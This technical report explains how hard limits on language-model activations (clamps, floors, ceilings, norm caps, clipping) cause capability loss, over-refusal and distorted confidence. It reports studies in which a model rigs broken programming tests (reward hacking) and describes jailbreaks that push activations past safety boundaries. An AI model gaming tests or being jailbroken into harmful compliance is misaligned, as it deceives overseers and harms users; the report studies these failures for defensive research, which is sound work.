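# Capability loss from hard limits on the internal activations of language models

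## What it means to limit a model's internal activations

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and converts the last of them into probabilities for the next word. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can change the lists partway through. A hard limit is a rule that makes such a change while the model runs, forcing some internal quantity to a fixed value or keeping it within a range, whatever the input text. Researchers have used hard limits to make models refuse dangerous requests more often, to stop them cheating on programming tests, and to keep them in a stable persona. The limits can also lower a model's scores on ordinary tasks, distort its confidence, and make it refuse harmless requests. The severity of these side effects depends partly on the geometry of the edit.

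### The residual stream, directions and features

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the token's current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the starting vector plus the output of every earlier layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, called the *residual stream*, as a channel that all the layers share. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into next-token probabilities. The vector computed at one layer for one token is an *activation*, written h below. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

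Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer writes stays there until another cancels it. An edit at layer 20 therefore reaches every later layer, including those whose work is unrelated to the behaviour the edit targets. A later layer can also write back what the edit removed, so a limit is only guaranteed to hold at the layer where it is applied. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) limited a quantity tied to a model's default persona, and had to do so at several layers at once before they saw useful effects.

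Single entries of an activation seldom mean much. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore work with *directions*. A direction v is a vector of length 1 associated with some behaviour or concept. The *component* of an activation h along v is the dot product h·v, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It measures how far the activation extends in that direction, and it can be negative.

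A common way to find a direction for a behaviour is to average the activations from texts that show it, average those from texts that do not, take the difference and scale it to length 1. The result depends on the choice of groups and token positions, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, and can contain more than the researcher wanted. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for reward hacking, which here means rigging a programming test instead of solving the problem. They contrasted passages where the model's reasoning turned to cheating with the rest of the same transcript, then did the same for passages where the model declined to cheat. The two directions overlapped, with a cosine of 0.35 (0 means no overlap, 1 means identical), though they should have been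 opposite or at least unrelated. The overlap apparently arose because both kinds of passage mark a decision near the end of a stretch of reasoning. The researchers subtracted one direction from the other to cancel the shared part.

The other route is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is an *SAE feature*. The encoder gives every feature a value for each activation, and most of these values are zero. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted an SAE to the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. It had 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active on any one token. Training doesn't label the features, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one means. The team listed the features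 that were active during a single refusal, of which there were fewer than 100, then forced candidates to a high value and counted how often the model refused.

### Six edits and two activations

The simplest edit is addition, h + αv, which moves every activation the same distance α along v. Projection-out, h − (h·v)v, removes the activation's component along v. A clamp, h + (c − h·v)v, sets that component to c, so projection-out is a clamp with c = 0.

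A cap changes an activation h only when its component h·v passes a threshold τ. A floor replaces h with h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0). If the component is above τ, the minimum is 0 and h is unchanged. If it is below τ, the minimum is the negative difference h·v − τ, and subtracting it raises the component to τ. Replacing min with max gives the matching ceiling. Lu and colleagues call their edit "activation capping" although it sets a minimum, whereas Meek and colleagues use "cap" for a ceiling. In this report, "cap" covers both. A floor and a ceiling can also be combined, as in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), which holds a component within a range.

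The last edit ignores v. A norm cap, h·min(1, R/‖h‖), shrinks any activation longer than R to length R and leaves its orientation alone.

To compare them, suppose activations have only two entries and v = (1, 0). The first entry is the component along v, and the second represents the rest of the activation. One prompt produces (2, 6) and another produces (7, 6), so they differ only along v, by 5. Let α = 3 and every other constant be 5.

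| Edit | (2, 6) becomes | (7, 6) becomes | Gap along v | Average distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 6) | (7, 6) | 5 | 0 |
| Addition, α = 3 | (5, 6) | (10, 6) | 5 | 3 |
| Ceiling, τ = 5 | (2, 6) | (5, 6) | 3 | 1 |
| Floor, τ = 5 | (5, 6) | (7, 6) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Clamp, c = 5 | (5, 6) | (5, 6) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Projection-out | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | 0 | 4.5 |
| Norm cap, R = 5 | (1.58, 4.74) | (3.80, 3.25) | 2.22 | 2.77 |

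Addition keeps the gap. A later layer that depends on the difference between the two prompts still has it to work with, although around a different level. The floor shrinks the gap to 2. The clamp and projection-out erase it: the two activations become the same vector, and from that vector no later layer can tell which prompt it came from. (Other tokens in the text may still carry the information.)

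The norm cap makes the second entries, which were equal beforehand, differ by about 1.5, because it shrinks the longer activation more. The difference along v has therefore produced a difference in the rest of the activation. Eshraghi and colleagues use a related correction, rescaling each edited activation to the length it had before the edit, but this imposes no common bound.

The last column shows that a hard limit need not change activations by a large amount. On average, the floor moves these activations half as far as addition does, but only the floor loses information.

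Clamping an SAE feature differs slightly from clamping a component. O'Brien and colleagues encode the activation h, replace the chosen feature's value zᵢ with c, decode, and add back the autoencoder's reconstruction error. With a linear decoder, these steps reduce to h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. This is the clamp formula with the encoder's value in place of the dot product. On a token where the feature is inactive, zᵢ is 0 and the edit just adds c·dᵢ. The clamp removes variation only among tokens where the feature was already active to varying degrees.

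### Hard, soft and in between

An edit maps its target quantity p, either a component or a length, to a value p′. A *hard limit* confines p′ to a set chosen in advance, for every possible input, by sending many values of p to the same p′. The graph of p′ against p is therefore flat everywhere for a clamp, below the minimum τ for a floor, and above the maximum R for a norm cap. *Soft steering* adds a constant α, so p′ = p + α. Its graph has slope 1 everywhere, p′ has no bound, and anyone who knows α can undo the edit exactly.

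An edit can limit the range of p without merging different values, or do the reverse. A saturating penalty such as p′ = 5·tanh(p/5) shrinks p more the further it is from zero, taking 2 to 1.90 and 7 to 4.43. It keeps p′ between −5 and 5 and keeps different values distinct, though large values end up so close together that the difference may be of little practical use. A gate adds to p only when a test is met, and it can merge values without limiting their range. For example, if it adds 3 whenever p is below 5, then 4 and 7 both end up at 7. Some gates reduce the addition gradually instead of switching it off. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), once a prompt's difference from the reference data passes a threshold, the steering strength falls linearly as the difference grows, until it reaches zero.

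Meek and colleagues see flattening as an advantage of capping, because less variation along a direction leaves a smaller range of activations to understand before one can vouch for the model's behaviour. They concede that the lost variation might harm performance over many generations, but report that they did not observe this in their own experiments. Much of the disagreement over hard limits is about whether the variation they remove was useful.

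### Collateral damage

*Collateral damage* is an unwanted change, relative to the unedited model, in behaviour that the edit was not meant to affect. A model that gets 60% on a test after an edit has lost nothing on that test if it got 60% before. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) run the edited and unedited models on the same prompts and orient every score so that higher is better. They then subtract the edited score from the unedited one, so a positive result means damage and a negative result means improvement.

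*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines "collateral damage" geometrically, as the average squared change in an activation's alignment with directions other than the target. The geometric and behavioural senses seem to be connected, since accuracy on six benchmarks fell as the geometric quantity rose in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But this is one model, and accuracy is only part of what can go wrong, so this report uses the term in its behavioural sense from here on.

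The damage takes three main forms.

- **Lost task ability** means worse answers: lower scores on tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) or GSM8K (school mathematics), or a poorer grasp of instructions.
- **Distorted confidence** is a loss of calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be correct.
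- **Over-refusal** means refusing a harmless request. XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting it, includes the question "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

A single score is not enough to measure the effects of an edit, because accuracy, confidence and refusal rate can change separately. Suppose a model scores two answers at 1 and 0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 73% and 27%. If an edit doubles the scores to 2 and 0, the top answer and the accuracy stay the same, but the model's confidence rises to 88%. Over-refusal is easier to mistake for lost ability, because benchmarks normally mark a refusal as a wrong answer. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this after clamping a refusal feature to a high value. Benchmark accuracy had dropped, but they found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The model was attempting the questions and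 getting them wrong, and on MMLU it had a marked tendency to pick option C.

### Why anyone would accept the risk

The edits need no retraining and leave the weights unchanged. An operator can adjust their strength, or turn them on for one conversation and off for the next with the same copy of the model. Most of the edits above add a dot product and a vector addition per token at each edited layer, which is a tiny share of the total computation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only on borderline prompts, where a separate classifier is unsure whether the request is safe. That would spare ordinary users most of the side effects. The edits require access to the model's internals, so only whoever runs the model can make them.

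In Meek and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-27B cheated in 27% of runs on programming tasks with deliberately broken tests. One ceiling on the reward-hacking direction cut this to 3%, while the share of ordinary problems solved went from 75% to 77%. With 60 runs per condition, the 90% interval around the 77% figure is 67% to 84%, so a loss of several points could easily have gone unnoticed.

Prompting is a strong alternative that also needs no retraining. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, and no form of activation steering produced a stronger effect than a tailored prompt without also causing more side effects. The comparison didn't include floors, ceilings or norm caps, so it doesn't show whether hard limits would do better. In the cheating experiments, however, a list of principles in the prompt reduced the cheating rate to 2%, about as low as the ceiling did.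 Meek and colleagues still argue for editing activations, because a well-crafted message from a user can override instructions in a prompt.

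## Why a limit on one quantity changes other behaviour

The clamp that made Phi-3 Mini refuse more often also made it worse at multiple-choice questions, which have nothing to do with refusal. Such side effects are common. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) found them across nine areas of safety-related behaviour but makes no claim about their cause. Four mechanisms could produce them: an edit can move other quantities that overlap with its target, push activations on ordinary text away from their usual values, erase differences that later layers use, or act so often that small disturbances add up. All four may operate in the same model, but some have much more experimental support than others.

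### Overlap with other directions

Suppose a later part of the model measures another concept with a *readout*, the dot product of the activation with a unit vector w. Moving the activation a distance δ along v changes the readout by δ(v·w), which is δ times the cosine between v and w. If the cosine is 0.2, a shift of 10 changes the readout by 2.

Addition uses the same δ on every token, so it changes the other readout by a constant amount. With a clamp, δ is c − h·v, so the change varies by token. If the component along v ranges from 0 to 10 and the clamp sets it to 5, a readout whose direction has cosine 0.2 with v rises by up to 1 on some tokens and falls by up to 1 on others.

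The usual explanation for the overlap is *superposition*, which *Spectral Superposition* (2026) defines as a network representing more features than its activations have dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be mutually perpendicular, so any further direction must overlap with at least one of the others.

But crowding alone doesn't force feature directions to overlap much. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a classical bound which implies that the average squared cosine between distinct pairs of d unit vectors in n dimensions is at least (d − n)/(n(d − 1)). The paper uses Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 entries, and an autoencoder with 65,536 features. For those numbers the minimum is about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.02. At that cosine, a shift of 10 along one direction would move a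 typical readout along another by 0.2.

The measured cosines between behaviours are often much larger. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the directions for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, and those for agreeableness and neuroticism −0.55. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), the cosine between the direction for giving in to a user who pushes without evidence and the direction for updating on real evidence ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets. These behaviours are related, so a model might well use shared machinery for them even if it had enough dimensions to represent them separately. Some of the overlap may also be measurement error, since a direction estimated from limited data can pick up whatever else co-occurs with the target, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points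 out. Superposition is therefore a plausible source of background overlap, but it is still only a hypothesis that it explains the side effects.

If overlap causes side effects, reducing it should reduce them. Miller and colleagues tested this by penalising overlap while fine-tuning an autoencoder, inserting the autoencoder into Gemma 2 2B and adapting the model around it. They then replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another in school mathematics problems, using 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with none, while mathematical accuracy stayed about the same. By their measure, disturbance to the other features was slightly lower with the strongest penalty than with none, but higher with both weaker penalties.

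Other attempts to remove overlap had mixed results. In the study of yielding and updating, after the two directions were made perpendicular, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5, though the number fell on one of the four models. Forcing all the personality directions to be perpendicular weakened the steering substantially, which suggests that the part they shared contributed to the steering effect.

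Nguyen and colleagues kept the same directions but changed how the activation is edited. For a fixed alignment with the target, they searched for the activation that least disturbs the directions used most in processing ordinary text. At the same steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with plain addition. Part of that gain may come from preserving the activation's length, which plain addition does not do.

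Overlap between steering directions predicts side effects poorly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and scored 67 behaviours each time. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The cosine between the two directions, which measures their overlap, explained at most 23% of the variation. It could not have explained all of it, because the cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered, while the side effects often differ. Where steering towards each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

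The formula δ(v·w) still holds, since it follows from algebra at the edited layer, but w is hard to choose. The direction that induces a behaviour may not be the one that later layers read, and those layers also transform the shift before it reaches the output. Ong and colleagues therefore used unedited text to estimate how a shift changes over the next four or five layers, and compared the result with probes that detect each behaviour. Among the largest effects they predicted, this method gave the correct sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

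Their control experiment also counts against crowding as the main cause. Steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, whereas the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector had a negligible effect on the formality, politeness or sentiment it produced. Pushes in most directions seem to have little effect on a model, and the ones that cause side effects are those that feed into something the model uses. Ong and colleagues tested only addition, so the size of these effects under a clamp or a cap is still unknown.

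### Zero is not a neutral value

Projection-out clamps a component to zero, a value it rarely has on ordinary text, so the edit also changes activations on ordinary text. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from the origin, and that the typical level of most behaviours in a network is not zero. They propose resetting the component to a reference average instead. If m is the average component on benign text, the edit becomes h − (h·v)v + mv.

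Suppose the activations on benign text have an average component of 4 along v, with a standard deviation of 1. Clamping that component to c moves the activations by a mean squared distance of (4 − c)² + 1. Deletion sets c to 0 and gives 17, so a typical token moves by about 4.1. Replacement by the mean sets c to 4 and gives 1, the lowest value any clamp can reach. If another readout's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with v, deletion lowers that readout by an average of 0.8 on benign text, while replacement by the mean leaves its average unchanged.

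*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the same idea to remove the component that marks a text's language, measured from the average activation rather than the origin. The experiments also test random changes to the activations, equal in length to the steering, to check that the results come from the steering's direction and not just from disturbing the activations.

Mean replacement provably changes activations on ordinary text less than deletion does, but there is little evidence on whether it also does less harm. Marshall and colleagues compared the two edits in a recurrent language model rather than a transformer. The model produced strings of digits and word fragments after deletion, but wrote coherently when the component was instead reset to its average over texts without the behaviour. Deletion had a much milder effect in Llama 2, a transformer, so the contrast may be mostly specific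 to the recurrent model.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), however, reports that in convolutional image networks, setting parts of the activations to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. One possible reason is that a component's average can be a value it rarely or never takes. For example, a component that is 0 on half of all tokens and 8 on the other half has an average of 4. Many units in image networks are off most of the time, so zero would be a more typical value for them than the average.

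SAE features are also off on most tokens, so switching one off changes the activations on little ordinary text, while forcing it to a high value changes them on nearly all of it. A component along a dense direction has some value on every token, so the benign average is usually the better choice. Lu and colleagues tried floors at four percentiles of the component's distribution and got the best balance of safety and capability at the 25th, which was close to the average for the model's normal assistant replies. This fits the argument, although they chose the threshold for its results and were not testing why it worked.

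### Variation that later layers may need

The damage a clamp does depends on how later layers would have used the differences it erases. For example, a component might be normally distributed around 2 for harmless requests and around 7 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the two kinds of request are equally common and a later layer responds whenever the component exceeds 4.5, the layer is wrong 0.6% of the time.

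Clamping the component to 5 puts it above the layer's threshold of 4.5 for every request, so the layer responds to all of them and is wrong half the time. Adding 3 instead preserves the differences between requests, but the threshold stays the same, so the layer responds to 69% of the harmless requests and is wrong 35% of the time overall. A ceiling of 5 causes no extra errors, because it changes only values that were already above the threshold. A ceiling of 4 keeps every value below the threshold, so the layer never responds.

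Addition therefore preserves the information, but later layers may not be able to use it, because their weights are fixed and suit the old values. A hard limit can be harmless or severely damaging depending on which side of a boundary it falls, and nobody can see these boundaries in advance. The example also assumes that the layer reads only this one direction, whereas a real model may represent the same distinction elsewhere in the activation.

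*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that when a prompt changes a model's behaviour, the strength of the resulting push varies significantly from token to token. A constant value therefore doesn't match what the model does by itself. This suggests that the variation may be useful in practice, but it doesn't show that removing it causes harm.

Experiments with speech suggest that removing it can even help. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) edited three systems that generate speech token by token, much as a language model generates text. They found a direction for speaking rate, then either added a multiple of it or clamped the component along it. The figures below are for strong slowing. The error rate is the percentage of words that a speech recogniser got wrong.

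| System | Error rate, unedited | Addition | Clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 6.6 | 86.1 | 8.6 |
| MOSS-TTS | 13.5 | 40.6 | 9.1 |
| CosyVoice2 | 7.3 | 55.3 | 16.2 |

With addition, Qwen3-TTS also failed to stop speaking in 92% of attempts; with the clamp it always stopped. But the clamp had drawbacks, including a weaker match to the voice being imitated, and at moderate speeds the better method depended on the system. Speaking rate may also be an unusually favourable case. Users often want a steady rate, so removing variation in it does little harm, but removing variation in how a model represents the danger of a request could hardly be as harmless.

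The nearest comparison in a language model is inconclusive. Meek and colleagues tested ceilings and addition along the same reward-hacking direction. Among settings that eliminated cheating, the model solved 72% and 73% of ordinary programming problems under two ceilings, and 77% and 70% under two strengths of addition. With so few runs, these differences are well within the noise. To isolate the effect of lost variation, an experiment would have to match a clamp and an addition on the average distance they move benign activations, then compare scores on ordinary tasks. None of these studies did this, so for now the mechanism is supported by derivation rather than by experiment.

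### How often a limit acts, and how far it moves the activation

A cap leaves most tokens untouched but can still affect most answers, because each answer contains many tokens. If a cap binds on 1% of benign tokens, and tokens are independent, it binds at least once in 99.3% of 500-token answers (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), and five times per answer on average.

Real tokens are not independent. If binding tokens always came in runs of ten, the answer would have 50 independent chances to hit the cap instead of 500, and the cap would bind in only 39.5% of answers. The average would still be five binding tokens per answer, but they would be concentrated in fewer answers.

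Enforcing a minimum on a component at several layers increases the number of corrections. If the minimum required a correction on 1% of tokens at each of eight layers, independently, 7.7% of tokens would receive at least one correction, and a 500-token answer would receive 40 corrections on average. The true number could be lower, because a component raised at one layer tends to stay raised at the next.

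A language model chooses each word based on all the earlier ones, so a correction that changes one word can change everything after it, even if the cap never takes effect again. If each correction had a 1% chance of changing a word, five corrections per answer would alter about 5% of answers, and a clamp that corrected all 500 tokens of each answer would alter 99.3%, though not necessarily for the worse. Verdini and colleagues observed this kind of feedback in generated speech. Under addition, speech kept accelerating throughout a long sentence, because the system generated each new token from the ones already edited. Under the clamp, it reached its new speed within a few words and stayed there. A hard limit can therefore work better than addition when there is feedback, because its correction shrinks as the component approaches the target.

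Eshraghi and colleagues came closest to a causal test of frequency. They steered each token at random with a fixed probability and kept the steering strength constant. In Gemma 2 2B, repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable another model finds the text) both rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Since the tokens were chosen at random, the extra steering must have caused the extra damage. But steering more tokens also increases the total push, so the experiment can't separate the effect of many small disturbances from that of a few large ones. It also steered by addition rather than with a cap, which selects tokens by their content.

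How often a cap binds is not enough to judge its harm, because a cap that binds often may change the activations very little. The table below gives the size of the correction in standard deviations of the benign component, assuming that this component follows a normal distribution and that tokens are independent.

| Limit | Share of tokens changed | Chance of acting in 500 tokens | Average correction where it acts | Average over all tokens |
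|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at 99.9th percentile | 0.1% | 39% | 0.28 | 0.0003 |
| Ceiling at 99th percentile | 1% | 99.3% | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| Ceiling at 95th percentile | 5% | almost 100% | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Ceiling at the mean | 50% | almost 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Clamp to the mean | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A ceiling at the 99th percentile and a clamp to the mean both act in nearly every answer, but the clamp moves the average token more than 200 times as far. When the ceiling acts on a token, a second readout whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the limited one moves by only 0.07 standard deviations on average. These figures assume a normal distribution, and the ceiling's rare corrections will be larger if the real distribution has heavier tails.

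Lu and colleagues applied their floor at every token, in eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B, and found no loss across four benchmarks at their best settings. If normal replies are spread evenly around their average, a floor near that average would raise the component on about half of ordinary tokens. Frequent intervention evidently does not have to cause measurable damage, at least when it pushes the model towards values it often produces anyway.

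Meek and colleagues combine frequency and size in one figure, the mean push per token. They divide each correction by the component's standard deviation given the rest of the activation, then average over all tokens, counting unchanged tokens as zero. This puts caps and addition on a common scale, but it can hide large, rare corrections. The mean push is 0.1 whether a method moves 1% of tokens by 10 standard deviations or every token by 0.1. They also measure the push on five programming tasks with rigged tests, where a ceiling on cheating should act more than in ordinary work. Judging a cap's side effects requires the share of benign tokens it changes and the size of those corrections, separately for each edited layer.

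## Caps on the size of activations

Setting a cap on size doesn't require averaging examples of the unwanted behaviour to find a direction to limit, because the cap depends only on how large an activation is. The argument for such caps as a safety measure is that attacks tend to push activations to unusual values, so keeping them in their usual range might keep the model's safety training effective. How much capability the model loses depends a good deal on how size is measured.

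### Three ways to limit size

A norm cap shrinks the whole vector, but other size limits act on each entry separately. Coordinate clipping replaces entries above c with c and entries below −c with −c, while a saturating penalty applies a tanh function to each entry. The table shows the effect of all three on the activation (12, 5).

| Edit | Result | Length | Ratio of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
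| None | (12, 5) | 13 | 2.4 |
| Norm cap, R = 6.5 | (6, 2.5) | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Clipping at ±6 | (6, 5) | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Penalty, 6·tanh(x/6) | (5.8, 4.1) | 7.1 | 1.4 |

Unlike the norm cap, clipping and the penalty both change the vector's direction, giving its smaller entries more relative weight. Clipping also limits the vector's length, but only loosely. A vector with 4,096 entries, each at most 6 in magnitude, can still have a length of 384.

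### Normalisation removes length

The layers of a transformer normalise the residual stream before using it, usually with a formula called RMSNorm. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) writes this as √d·h/‖h‖, where h is the residual stream vector and d is its number of entries. (A learned scale for each entry follows, but it can be folded into the next layer's weights.) The formula gives every vector a length of √d, which is 64 for a stream of 4,096 entries. Doubling h doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so the output stays the same.

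After the last layer, the model normalises the residual vector once more before computing word probabilities. Multiplying the vector by any positive number before this step therefore has almost no effect on the probabilities. Small differences can come from rounding and from the tiny constant that most implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Capping the vector's norm at that point can't make the model safer, less capable or less confident.

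Earlier in the network, the stream's length does matter, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Suppose the stream has length 100 and a later layer adds a vector of length 10. If an edit halves the stream's length, the layer still receives the same normalised input and adds the same vector, but that vector is now 20% of the stream's length instead of 10%. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream, it turns the stream by 11.3° instead of 5.7°.

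Shrinking a token's residual stream affects every later layer. Suppose a cap halves the stream h, and the next layer adds F. The result, h/2 + F, equals ½(h + 2F), and the next normalisation removes the ½. The same reasoning applies at each later layer, so halving the stream is equivalent to doubling everything that later layers write for that token. A norm cap that shrinks the stream fifteenfold is equivalent to multiplying those layers' outputs by fifteen. The cap therefore reduces the influence of early layers relative to late ones, which isn't obviously related to harm.

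### A few very large coordinates do necessary work

Some coordinates are enormous in normal operation. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted an entry as massive if it exceeded 100 and was at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In this literature "activation" means a single entry, so massive entries are called "spikes" below. In Llama 2 7B they found at most four spikes among about 40,000 entries, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

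They then changed the spikes at the layer where they first appear. Setting all four to zero cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, about what guessing would give. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no damage. The spikes hardly vary between texts (the largest was about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141), so the model seems to use them as constants, and fixing them at their averages removes almost no variation.

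That test used two Llama 2 models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated it on 18 models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), and the results were much more mixed. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where higher values mean worse predictions.

| Model | Unedited | Spikes set to zero | Spikes set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
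| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing the spikes with their mean was harmless in every model, while the damage from setting them to zero ranged from catastrophic to barely noticeable, even between two sizes of Gemma 3. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would be damaged. The damage tended weakly to be worse in models where the spikes rise suddenly in the first few layers, stay level and fall suddenly at the end.

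Later work partly explains the collapse. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, one or two early blocks write the spikes, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and a few late blocks cancel them by writing opposite values. After normalisation, the spikes dominate the token's vector, so the layers in between receive nearly the same vector for every token with spikes. Attention heads make use of these near-constant tokens, because a head's weights over the tokens it can see must sum to 1. Many heads put much of that weight on one such token, which is then called an *attention sink*.

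*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested whether the spikes cause the sinks by removing the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token at the layers where spikes arise. After this change, no sinks formed at any depth. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that spikes and sinks together keep attention from mixing tokens too much. If that is right, the representations of different tokens would become too similar in a model without its spikes.

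The spikes may also be easier to destroy than their size suggests. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they emerge within one layer, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single entry in the input to a feed-forward block determines whether they appear. Clipping that entry below the level that triggers the spikes would presumably prevent them, even if the spikes themselves were never clipped.

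Language models trained with bounded activations from the start seem to do just as well as standard ones, at least in perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different forms of normalisation. The standard design reached a perplexity of 10.1, with activation spikes of up to 3,818. A design that also normalises each block's output reached 9.8, with spikes of up to 520, and one that replaces normalisation with a bounded tanh function reached 10.0, with a maximum of 153. Attention sinks survived in both alternatives. The risk comes from imposing a bound after training, when the weights already rely on the spikes.

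Setting a spike to zero is also harsher than capping it. In Llama 2 13B, the first token has two spikes, of sizes 1,264 and 781. Clipping both at 100 would leave them with a combined length of 141, against about 42 for all the other entries together (assuming these are normally distributed with the median size of 0.4 that Sun, Chen and colleagues report), so the token would still look mostly like a sink. The zeroing experiments show that spikes can be essential, but a moderate clip would probably do less damage.

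### Evidence from low-precision arithmetic

Engineers clip activations to store them in fewer bits, a purpose unrelated to safety. A four-bit number can take only 16 values. The usual conversion scales a set of entries so that the largest fits the format. If one entry is 1,000 and the rest are near 0.5, the rest all round to zero.

Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization*, clipped activations at the 99.9th percentile before converting them to FP4. This raised the cosine similarity between the original and converted values from 92.2% to 98.8%, because clipping prevented more rounding error than the error it introduced. A safety cap in full precision would introduce clipping error without this benefit.

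When the researchers kept the clipped-off remainder in a separate high-precision matrix and added its contribution back, similarity rose to 99.6%. Models of 1.3, 7 and 13 billion parameters trained this way, with clipping at the 99th percentile, ended with slightly higher training loss than standard models, but their average scores on nine tests were within 0.6 percentage points of the standard models' scores. This is weak evidence about clipping a finished model with no compensation, because the method restores what it clips and the models learned with it in place. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes a similar method, with an optional extra branch to recover the information that saturation discards from a few outlier directions.

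Parvathy, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *SPARQLe*, come closer to the case of interest because they clip models that have already been trained. They warn that clipping every activation tensor introduces substantial error, which spreads through later layers. An error in one entry is multiplied by the weights applied to that entry, so they clip only the entries with the smallest weights, and learn separate thresholds for each layer. Their clip moves middling values into a smaller range and leaves the largest unchanged, so their error figures don't apply to a cap on outliers. Their point about weights still applies, because a model can depend much more on one coordinate than on another of the same size, and a uniform clip ignores this difference.

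The effect of a uniform clip also depends on where it is centred. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) traces the dominant outliers in four-bit training largely to an offset that tokens share. A clip centred on zero would reduce that offset on ordinary text, much as projection-out does along a single direction.

### Activation Boundary Defense

The best-known attempt to use a size limit as a safety measure is Activation Boundary Defense, from *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024). It is designed to counter jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Gao, Geng and colleagues compared over 30,000 prompts and concluded that jailbreaks move activations out of the region that plainly harmful requests occupy, where the model normally refuses. The defence tries to push the activations back into that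 region.

It replaces each coordinate x with

x′ = α·tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the average coordinate at that layer, and α and β are constants for the layer. The result always lies within α of μ. This is a saturating penalty, so it isn't a hard limit in the strict sense.

Gao and colleagues intend the penalty to leave normal values alone and act on outliers. Near μ the curve has slope αβ, so it preserves small deviations only if αβ is close to 1. The search for good constants started with α = 1 and β = 0.5, which give a slope of 0.5. With μ = 0, these constants turn 0.2 into 0.1 and 10 into 1.0, so the penalty halves ordinary coordinates as well as flattening extreme ones. Another constant, initially one half, sets the fraction of coordinates that the penalty affects.

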